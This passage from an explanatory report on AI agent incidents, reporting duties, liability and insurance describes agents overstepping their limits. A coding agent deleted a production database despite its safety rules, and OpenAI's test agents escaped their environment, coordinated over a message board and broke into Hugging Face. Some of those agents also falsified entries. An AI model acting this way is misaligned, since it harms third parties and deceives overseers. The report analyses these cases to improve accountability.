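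It is still unclear why the agent deleted the database. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed and had broken its safety rules, which he calls a confession. But a model generates such an explanation after the event from the text in front of it, so the explanation may not describe what caused the deletion. The agent's full trace would be better evidence, as would tests by Cursor and Anthropic of whether they could reproduce the behaviour. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement when Railway announced the recovery.

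### When one company supplies and runs the agents

An intrusion in July 2026 suggests that these responses were slow only partly because several companies had to cooperate. OpenAI was model provider, integrator and deployer at once, since it had trained the models, built the agents and run them on its own systems to test their hacking ability. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July.

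According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert earlier, on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test, which were exchanging messages through an internal service, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of that service. They took it offline and repaired it, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

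Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said that an autonomous agent system was responsible but that it didn't know which model was involved. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's responders connected their company's agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert. After another alert, they found that logins the agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen.

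OpenAI shut down the test and, by 25 July, all use of the model mainly responsible. It didn't need another company's consent because it owned the whole system. But what one team knew had not reached the people who needed it, which can also happen between two companies. OpenAI now plans to define which signals require escalation and who may pause a system, isolate it or notify outsiders. A wholesaler and its integrator could usefully write down the same decisions before an incident.

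The safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face, which wanted to use such models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands, and no contract with OpenAI would have prevented this. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead, and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident. A small business could make sure that its security adviser has one.

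OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators had direct access to more than a thousand complete transcripts but still lacked a full view. The data omitted a small part of the activity and was so large that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some entries, though on a small scale.

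The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed alerts relies on OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also acknowledges that some of its decisions about wording and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in.

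### Who must report what to whom

Reporting duties depend on a company's role and the kind of harm. The table lists the main duties, and its AI Act rows follow the 2024 text.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the regulator | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national regulator | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
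| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Without undue delay |
| EU data protection law | A processor, then the controller | The processor tells the controller, which tells the regulator | Without undue delay, then 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, to a suitable authority |
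| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | The state | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadlines for high-risk systems will matter little until December 2027, when the main high-risk rules start to apply. After that, Article 73 will require a provider to investigate, and the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. An integrator that repairs the system before telling them could therefore break the law, although it could still switch the system off.

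California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. A "critical safety incident" is, broadly, an injury or death caused by the theft of model weights or by loss of control of a model, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, but the loss of PocketOS's database plainly does not qualify.

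Data protection law has the most useful structure for a chain of companies, because it requires a company that processes data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach, whatever the system is for. It could apply to the invoice fraud if the supplier were a sole trader. The fraudster's change to the account number might then count as a personal data breach at the data service, which would have to report it unless it was unlikely to put the trader at risk. If the supplier were a company, none of the laws in the table would require anyone to report the €48,000 fraud.

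### Incidents that never reach the model provider

A model provider has to report serious incidents involving its most powerful models, but it can only report those it knows about, and the AI Act doesn't require the deployer or the integrator to inform it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure by providers do not deal adequately with responsibility split between companies, a weakness that incident reporting shares.

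In the invoice case, the report would probably go no further than the integrator, which would find the false directory entry, add a hold on changed accounts and close the wholesaler's complaint.

When an incident report has to pass through several companies, it can be lost at each step. Suppose 40 wholesalers suffer similar frauds, half of them tell their integrators that an agent was involved, and half of those integrators tell the model provider. The provider then hears of only ten frauds. If each wholesaler uses a different integrator, no integrator hears of more than one, so none has reason to suspect a pattern.

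Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most powerful models should consider searching news, social media and incident databases, and inviting reports from companies that build on their models. Such searches would easily have found PocketOS's story, because Crane published it and the press covered it, but they would miss a loss that a wholesaler absorbed quietly. An integrator can help by sending the model provider the request number, the model version and a short description of the incident, at an address that engineers read.

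### What case reports can show about frequency

These cases show that such failures can happen and where the response slowed down, but they can't show how often the failures happen. Writers and journalists choose dramatic incidents, and victims with an audience are more likely to be heard. Lemkin, for example, was a well-known investor who wrote about his experiment as it went along. Cases in which a clerk noticed the problem and stopped the agent rarely become public.

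Estimating a frequency also requires a denominator, the number of times agents did similar work. If the public knew of ten deleted databases and agents had done ten million comparable jobs, the rate of known deletions would be one in a million. If only one deletion in a hundred became public, the true rate would be one in ten thousand. The job count and the share of deletions made public are invented here, because nobody has published reliable figures for either.

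Even the number of incidents is hard to establish, because the Drift theft could count as one incident or as more than 700. Databases can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", but AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page notes that Railway helped to recover the data. A researcher who relied on the OECD's summary would overstate the permanent loss, although the disruption was real.

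According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of further incidents at the major AI companies and wants those companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. These companies build and test the most capable models, often under unusual conditions, so the count is a poor guide to how often incidents occur with purchasing or recruitment agents. To estimate that rate, a group of deployers would have to record every incident, including those they caught in time, and the number of jobs their agents completed.

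## Deciding who pays for harm

Once investigators have reconstructed the six payments, the wholesaler knows how it lost €48,000 but not whether it can recover any of the money. It has to show that a company breached a duty owed to it and that the breach caused the loss, and the company has to be able to pay. The table applies these steps to two earlier cases. For the hospital case, we assume that the update to one vendor's risk score delays another vendor's alarm and that the delay injures the 78-year-old patient.

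| Step | Invoice fraud | Hospital injury |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffered the loss? | The wholesaler, which still has to pay the supplier | The patient |
| Which duty did somebody break? | Perhaps a term of the integrator's contract; perhaps none | The hospital's duty to treat her safely; a vendor's duty not to sell defective software |
| What caused the loss? | The false directory entry, together with the lack of a hold on changed accounts | The late alarm and the early discharge |
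| What can the victim prove? | Little without the integrator's and the data service's logs | Little without records from the vendors |
| Who can pay? | The integrator, up to its liability cap | The hospital and any solvent vendor |

Regulatory duties matter at the second step, because a court may treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness. But a fine goes to the state and does not compensate the victim.

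### Contract and negligence

The supplier has the easiest claim, because the wholesaler still owes it the price. The wholesaler might have a counterclaim if the supplier was careless with its own login.

Passing the loss on is harder. The wholesaler can sue the integrator under their contract, but it has no contract with the data service or the model provider, so it would have to sue them for negligence. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Courts in England and many US states seldom compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on some responsibility for the claimant's finances. The data service might have done so if it had told customers that they could safely rely on its entries when making payments, but the model provider almost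 certainly did not.

### When an agent replaces an employee

Agency law deals with people who act for others. A company has to honour a contract that it authorised its sales manager to sign. Under the related rule of vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them well. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

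In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that they could claim a discount after the flight. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in Schneier's account, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was small, the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the tribunal relied on the airline's own failure to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Schneier also describes a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, despite Google's argument that users could check them. In both cases the company itself had published the false statement, so the decisions offer little guidance on agents built by several companies.

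English law probably stops short of what Schneier wants. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce, a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, limits the statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement doesn't bind courts, but they will probably consult it.

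Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the final text, in which the taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, and software is not a legal person. Suppose a car park attendant carelessly lowers a barrier onto a cyclist. The attendant's employer has to pay, however careful it was. If an AI agent lowers the barrier, the cyclist's claim is harder, because the cyclist has to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

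The final statement closes part of this gap. Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that an organisation stays liable for them whoever or whatever does the work. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The injured patient could therefore probably recover damages from the hospital without proving that the hospital was careless to use the alarm system.

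To prove causation, a claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. That would be easy to show in the invoice case, if there was a breach. But the test works badly when several small faults add up. Suppose three careless vendors each delay an alarm by ten minutes, and a patient comes to harm after fifteen. Correcting any one fault would still leave a delay of twenty minutes, so each vendor could say that its breach made no difference. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not instead ask whether each breach "materially contributed" to the damage, as they already do in some industrial disease cases.

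Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* takes the view that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when bad actors misuse an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous. They are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The invoice fraud is harder to classify because it has features of both: a criminal altered the data, but the agent then made the payment autonomously, without anyone misusing it directly. The wholesaler would argue that payment fraud is among the most foreseeable risks of a payment agent, which is a good argument against the integrator but a weaker one against a model provider that sold a general-purpose model.

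### A €100,000 injury and an insolvent vendor

Suppose the patient's damages are €100,000. A court finds the alarm vendor 50% responsible, the risk-score vendor 30% and the hospital 20%. The alarm vendor is insolvent and uninsured and can pay nothing.

If each company is liable only for its own share, the patient receives €30,000 from the risk-score vendor and €20,000 from the hospital. She bears the remaining €50,000 herself, although she did nothing wrong.

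Under joint and several liability, she may claim the whole loss from any liable party. If she chooses the hospital, it pays €100,000 and then seeks contributions from the others. Depending on national law, the court may leave the alarm vendor's €50,000 with the hospital or divide it between the two solvent parties in proportion to their shares, here three to two.

| Rule | Patient receives | Risk-score vendor pays in the end | Hospital pays in the end |
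|---|---|---|---|
| Liability by share | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Joint and several; the shortfall stays with the hospital | €100,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Joint and several; the solvent parties divide the shortfall | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |

Some places mix the two rules. California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and liability by share to pain and suffering. If €60,000 of the patient's loss were economic, she would receive all €60,000 and half of the remaining €40,000, or €80,000 in total.

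Joint and several liability lets the patient collect compensation without first working out each party's exact share of the fault, which would be very difficult when four vendors hold the records. The usual complaint is that a party with a small share of the fault and a lot of money ends up paying for everyone, and the hospital might well feel this way about paying €70,000 for a 20% share. But somebody has to bear the insolvent vendor's share, and the hospital at least chose that vendor and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the patient had no say.

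### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability compensates people harmed by defective products without requiring proof that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and settles an old argument by listing software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or as a cloud service. The maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its name on somebody else's system or develops one for its own use. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

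A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product may learn after sale and how other products likely to be used with it may affect it. A product that works perfectly on its own can therefore be defective because of the risks that arise when it is used with others.

The alarm system was safe when the hospital bought it and became unsafe only when the risk-score vendor changed its scores. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect is due to a missing safety update that the manufacturer was still able to send. If the alarm vendor could have adjusted its thresholds remotely, it would probably be liable to the patient. The same reasoning might not apply to the risk-score vendor, whose update made its own product more accurate.

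The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If the hospital's systems are older, the previous rules still apply until a substantial modification effectively creates a new product.

### Models and tools as components

A victim can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the finished product. An agent's components would probably include the model. Suppose a company sells a home-care agent that runs on a rented model, and the agent tells a diabetic man to take ten times his usual dose of insulin. He could claim from the company. If the model itself was defective, he could also claim from the model provider, and the two would be jointly and severally liable.

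The model provider has a defence if the problem lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions that product's maker gave it. The provider would argue that everyone knows language models occasionally get numbers wrong, and that the integrator should have checked each dose with ordinary software. That argument might succeed, but it would be less convincing if the provider had advertised its model for medical use. A warning in the documentation wouldn't be enough by itself, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

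Tool providers are a more difficult case. The Directive doesn't treat pure information as a product, so a list of account numbers is not one. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the product's maker supplied the service or agreed to its connection. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, which is similar to a supplier directory in an invoice agent. A maker doesn't agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. If an agent finds a service through a web search, the agent's maker is therefore probably not liable for defects in that service, although the agent itself might be defective for relying on it.

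Neither a contract nor a hacker's involvement can reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. The caps discussed earlier affect only how companies divide the compensation among themselves afterwards. A small software company can agree with the integrator using its software that the integrator won't seek repayment from it. This protects small component makers but leaves the integrator paying for their mistakes.

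### Getting and using the evidence

A claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in two ways.

Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court may require the defendant to compile scattered records into a readable document, and it must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them. But the duty to disclose falls on the defendant, and the European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the alarm vendor, she can't use the Directive to obtain the risk-score vendor's logs. Victims therefore have a reason to sue every company in the chain, including some that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

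The court must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | A defect | The alarm vendor withholds its logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The alarm system lacks a log that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | No alarm sounds when a patient's heart stops |
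| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | A patient deteriorates after a late alarm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model ignored the patient's readings |

The last presumption matters most for AI. A recital mentions machine learning and adds that the claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. But she must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, which may be hard if the vendor has deleted the records. A company can disclose only evidence it still has, so it might gain from a short retention period unless another law requires it to keep the log. A judge would probably be suspicious, though, if the company deleted the log after the patient complained.

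### Why the Directive doesn't help the wholesaler

The wholesaler cannot claim under the Directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. Under the recitals, "pure economic loss" should also not by itself trigger liability. The €48,000 is pure economic loss because the payments injured nobody and damaged no property, so a sole trader who lost money in the same way could not recover it under these rules either.

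The Directive also excludes several other harms from the earlier cases. It doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by the CV-ranking tool would need to rely on other laws. It covers lost or corrupted data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, which excludes PocketOS's booking database. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its own AI agent with the client, and the Directive wouldn't change that.

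The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims by providing for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the fault had caused the AI system's output. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. The disclosure rule would not have helped the wholesaler, because the invoice agent isn't high-risk.

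### Progress in the member states

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

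Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed the new act on 8 October and that the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

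National laws will differ in places, even though the Directive mostly requires uniform rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that most countries keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland's draft omits it, which could matter when harm comes from a new kind of interaction between agents. The German and Slovak drafts left out the special rule for small software makers, and Germany explained that its ordinary contract law made the rule unnecessary. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty, which would make the last presumption in the table easier to use. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

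### Liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI agents, so most claims rely on state law or older federal statutes. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

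If California law governed the invoice case, none of the companies could defend itself by saying that the model had decided to pay the fraudster. They could still blame each other, because AB 316 allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The integrator could argue, for example, that the data service's weak checks had caused the loss.

Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that several familiar doctrines are also hard to apply when agents from different companies call each other. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, but an agent may choose another agent while it runs. Agency law depends on a person having authorised the action, and perhaps nobody authorised that particular combination of agents. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but only if records show what passed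 between them. Srinivasan would require companies to log each handover between agents. Legislators could then choose joint and several liability, liability by share, or a presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

The presumption has some appeal in the invoice agent's case, because the integrator could have added a hold on changed accounts more easily than anyone else. It's less fair when the coordinating agent comes from a two-person firm and the error comes from a model that thousands of firms use. Letting the firm disprove the presumption would help only if it could get the evidence.

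### Cases that reached the vendor

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing the company that supplied employers' screening software, not the employers that rejected him. The court let the discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. It hasn't ruled that Workday discriminated, but the decision matters for tools like the CV-ranking product because a rejected applicant can identify one vendor more easily than the flaws in many employers' recruitment processes.

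PYMNTS also reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request, because Amazon had not agreed to the access. Perplexity has appealed. If the ruling stands, an integrator could be liable to a tool provider even when the user approved everything the agent did.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case could help establish what precautions a model provider must take when testing agents. It will probably do less to clarify how blame should be divided among companies, because OpenAI filled all the main roles itself. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI on a product liability theory.

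### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". One advantage of lawsuits is that a court can examine what happened even if no legislator foresaw it.

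They also need to show that somebody broke a law. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc also reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable under current law. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits gives companies little reason to prevent some of the most serious incidents.

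Two proposals would fill part of the gap. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would have to pay for harm if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The senators' bill would reward a developer for good safeguards, but a victim would have to show what reasonable safeguards were. Trahan's draft would spare the victim that argument, but the developer might have to pay for harm that an integrator could have prevented more cheaply. Neither proposal was law when Stanciuc reported on them in October.

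### Deployers first, or model providers directly?

Under one simple arrangement, the deployer would compensate the victim and then recover the money from its suppliers. A customer or patient usually knows who the deployer is but has never heard of the model provider. The deployer also chose to use the agent, decided how much to let it do, and keeps the savings. Schneier proposes something close to this, and it works very well for the supplier in the invoice case.

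A deployer that pays for harm cannot always recover the money from the suppliers responsible. A hospital that pays €100,000 for a supplier's mistake but can recover only €5,000 under its contract bears the remaining €95,000 itself. Small claims may not be worth pursuing. Suppose a weakness in one model costs 1,000 deployers €2,000 each, or €2 million in total, and the model provider could have removed it for €200,000. If a claim against the provider costs €5,000 to bring, no deployer will bring one, and the provider saves €200,000 by leaving the weakness in place.

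Letting victims sue the model provider directly would not automatically solve this. Their individual claims may be even smaller, so suing would be worthwhile only if they joined together or one of them was seriously injured. The provider could also reasonably object that it doesn't know about the wholesaler's €10,000 limit or the hospital's alarm thresholds. If it had to pay for every bad use, it would probably raise prices or prohibit useful applications. Bessent's term "creators" doesn't settle who should pay, since the integrator and the model provider both created the agent.

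For physical injuries, the Directive's arrangement is probably better than either extreme. The victim can sue whichever manufacturer is easiest to find, and a model provider can still show that the integrator's design was to blame. For losses between businesses, starting with the deployer is more reasonable, because it can limit how much money the agent controls and negotiate a higher liability cap. Neither arrangement is much help to the delivery drivers whom the agents offered fewer routes. They have no injury to claim for under the Directive and no contract with the integrator, so they would depend on employment, discrimination and data protection law.

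### Insurance

If the insolvent alarm vendor had carried €50,000 of suitable insurance, the choice between the liability rules would have mattered much less. The Directive does not oblige manufacturers to insure themselves. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. It also requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

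Existing insurance policies may not cover losses caused by agents. General liability insurance typically covers injury and property damage, not a payment to the wrong account. Cyber insurance usually covers break-ins, but nobody broke into the wholesaler's systems. Crime insurance often covers payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, but an insurer might argue that such a policy does not apply when the fraudster deceives software instead. The wholesaler should ask for written confirmation that its policy covers payments made by its agent.

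Some insurers also exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Because the exclusions are optional, two companies with apparently similar policies may have quite different cover. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warned on 1 December that the new product liability act could leave gaps in businesses' policies. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product, cyber and professional liability policies with the Directive, and to check exclusions, the countries covered and any promises to compensate customers.

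Insurers have also developed specialist policies. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than their suppliers guaranteed, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters for losses from AI errors. A policy like Munich Re's would pay only if a supplier had guaranteed the aspect of performance that failed. A guarantee based on an ordinary performance target would not have covered the invoice agent, since it paid all six invoices on time.

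An insurer has to estimate how often an agent will cause a loss and how large the loss could be. For the invoice agent, it would sensibly ask to see:

| Evidence | What it tells the insurer |
|---|---|
| The inventory of parts and permissions | Which outside companies could cause a loss |
| Limits on total payments | The largest loss before somebody has to approve a payment |
| Results of whole-workflow tests, with dates | Whether the controls work with the current model |
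| Audits of the clerks who approve payments | Whether human approval reduces the risk |
| Sample traces and retention periods | Whether the insurer could investigate a claim |
| Supplier contracts | How much it could recover from other companies |

The last row matters because an insurer that pays a victim can often take over the victim's claim. The Directive expressly allows this for product liability. An insurer with many such claims could afford to sue a model provider when no single deployer could, which would restore some of the pressure on the provider.

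Insurers will find it difficult to cover weaknesses that many customers share. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 wholesalers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €48,000, so it expects to pay €480,000 a year. If the losses are independent, it will have about ten claims in a typical year and rarely more than twenty. If all the wholesalers use the same model and the same flaw affects them together, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then claims totalling €48 million at once. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs much larger reserves in the second, so it will charge more, limit its total exposure to any one model, or exclude the risk.

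## Giving someone oversight of the whole chain

An insurer worried about one flaw affecting 1,000 customers at once needs to know how many of them use the same model. No company in the invoice agent's chain could tell the insurer this, because each sees only its own part. Somebody would have to collect this information from all the companies and, ideally, have the power to act on it.

The table compares four arrangements, with the invoice agent in mind.

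| Arrangement | What the overseer would see | What it could stop | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead company, such as the integrator | The agent, its logs and whatever suppliers disclose | Its own agent, for every customer | Falls on one company, which raises its prices | The company can't inspect suppliers bigger than itself, or goes bankrupt |
| A shared-responsibility scheme | Each company sees its own part | Each company can stop its own part | Low, mostly the work of agreeing on a table and updating it | A risk between two parts belongs to neither company |
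| An independent auditor with access to every party | Every part, at the time of the audit | Nothing directly, but it can refuse to sign | High for a single workflow | Its findings go out of date, and it may depend on its clients for fees |
| A public body that pools information | Reports from many chains, in little detail | Whatever the law allows, perhaps a product across a whole market | Public money, plus reporting by every company | Reports arrive late or not at all, or nobody has time to read them |

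A shared-responsibility scheme is the cheapest option, and the table of controls for the invoice agent was a small example. Strictly speaking, it has no overseer, because it divides the work without giving anyone a view of the whole chain.

### The certificate holder in aviation

A US airline needs an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's rules make the airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it pays another company to maintain them. The manufacturer holds a separate certificate for the design and must report certain dangerous defects to the FAA, which can order every airline that flies that model to fix the defect or ground the aircraft. A fault that one airline discovers can therefore lead to repairs at all the others. No similar system connects the wholesaler to other users of the same invoice agent.

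Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one passenger. Certificates are only one reason for this very good record. Better engines, better training and the reporting of near misses also contributed.

A lead company can still fail to oversee its contractors, as ValuJet did in 1996, when one of its airliners caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without their safety caps and labelled them as empty, and the airline didn't know what was in the boxes. Federal investigators blamed the contractor, the airline for not supervising it properly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

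The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's 737 MAX. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and didn't fully understand software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so its power to stop a product worked well once it had the facts.

The comparison with agents fails mainly because agents change faster than aircraft. An agent with web access can start relying on a new data source halfway through a job, whereas an airliner's engine supplier can't change during a flight. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, and model providers release new models far more often than every five years. An agent's errors can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. The wholesaler learned of six wrong payments only because the supplier complained.

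### The authorised self-driving entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making one company answer for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. This "authorised self-driving entity", probably the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer, must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of doing the job. It commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when it gives a proper warning.

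Reed and colleagues point to the Act's safety standard, under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They suggest that, at least until better measures exist, AI in other regulated work should similarly perform as well as a person would in the same situation. This test would be quite useful for the invoice agent, because a careful clerk who saw six invoices in a row go to a new account would probably have telephoned the supplier. It is less useful for harms that no single clerk could cause, such as making the same mistake at a thousand businesses on the same morning.

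The government announced in 2025 that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027, so it has no record to judge yet. A case from California suggests that one likely weakness is relying on the responsible company for information. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which developed the software and operated the fleet, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. Having one responsible company made it easy to stop the whole fleet, and the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. But the authorities relied on Cruise to tell them what had happened, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

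A self-driving developer also controls much more than an integrator. It chooses the sensors, writes or approves the software and decides where the vehicle may go. The invoice agent's integrator controls neither the supplier directory nor the wholesaler's approval limit. This approach therefore better suits an agent with a short, fixed list of tools, or one that a single company trains, builds and sells. For other agents, the lead company would need a contractual right to information from every supplier in the chain, and liability rules that start with the deployer don't provide that right.

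### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud companies have used shared-responsibility schemes for over a decade. In Amazon's scheme, the company is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning the customer's data and who can access it. The boundary depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, while Amazon does this for a customer that rents a managed database.

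The best-known test of the scheme came in 2019, when an attacker exploited a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Amazon's cloud. Amazon said its services had worked as designed, and a US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million. The scheme made it fairly clear that the firewall was Capital One's responsibility, but it hadn't prevented the theft. Although the fault wasn't Amazon's, the company introduced a more secure way for virtual machines to obtain their login credentials later that year, which made that kind of attack harder for any customer that adopted it.

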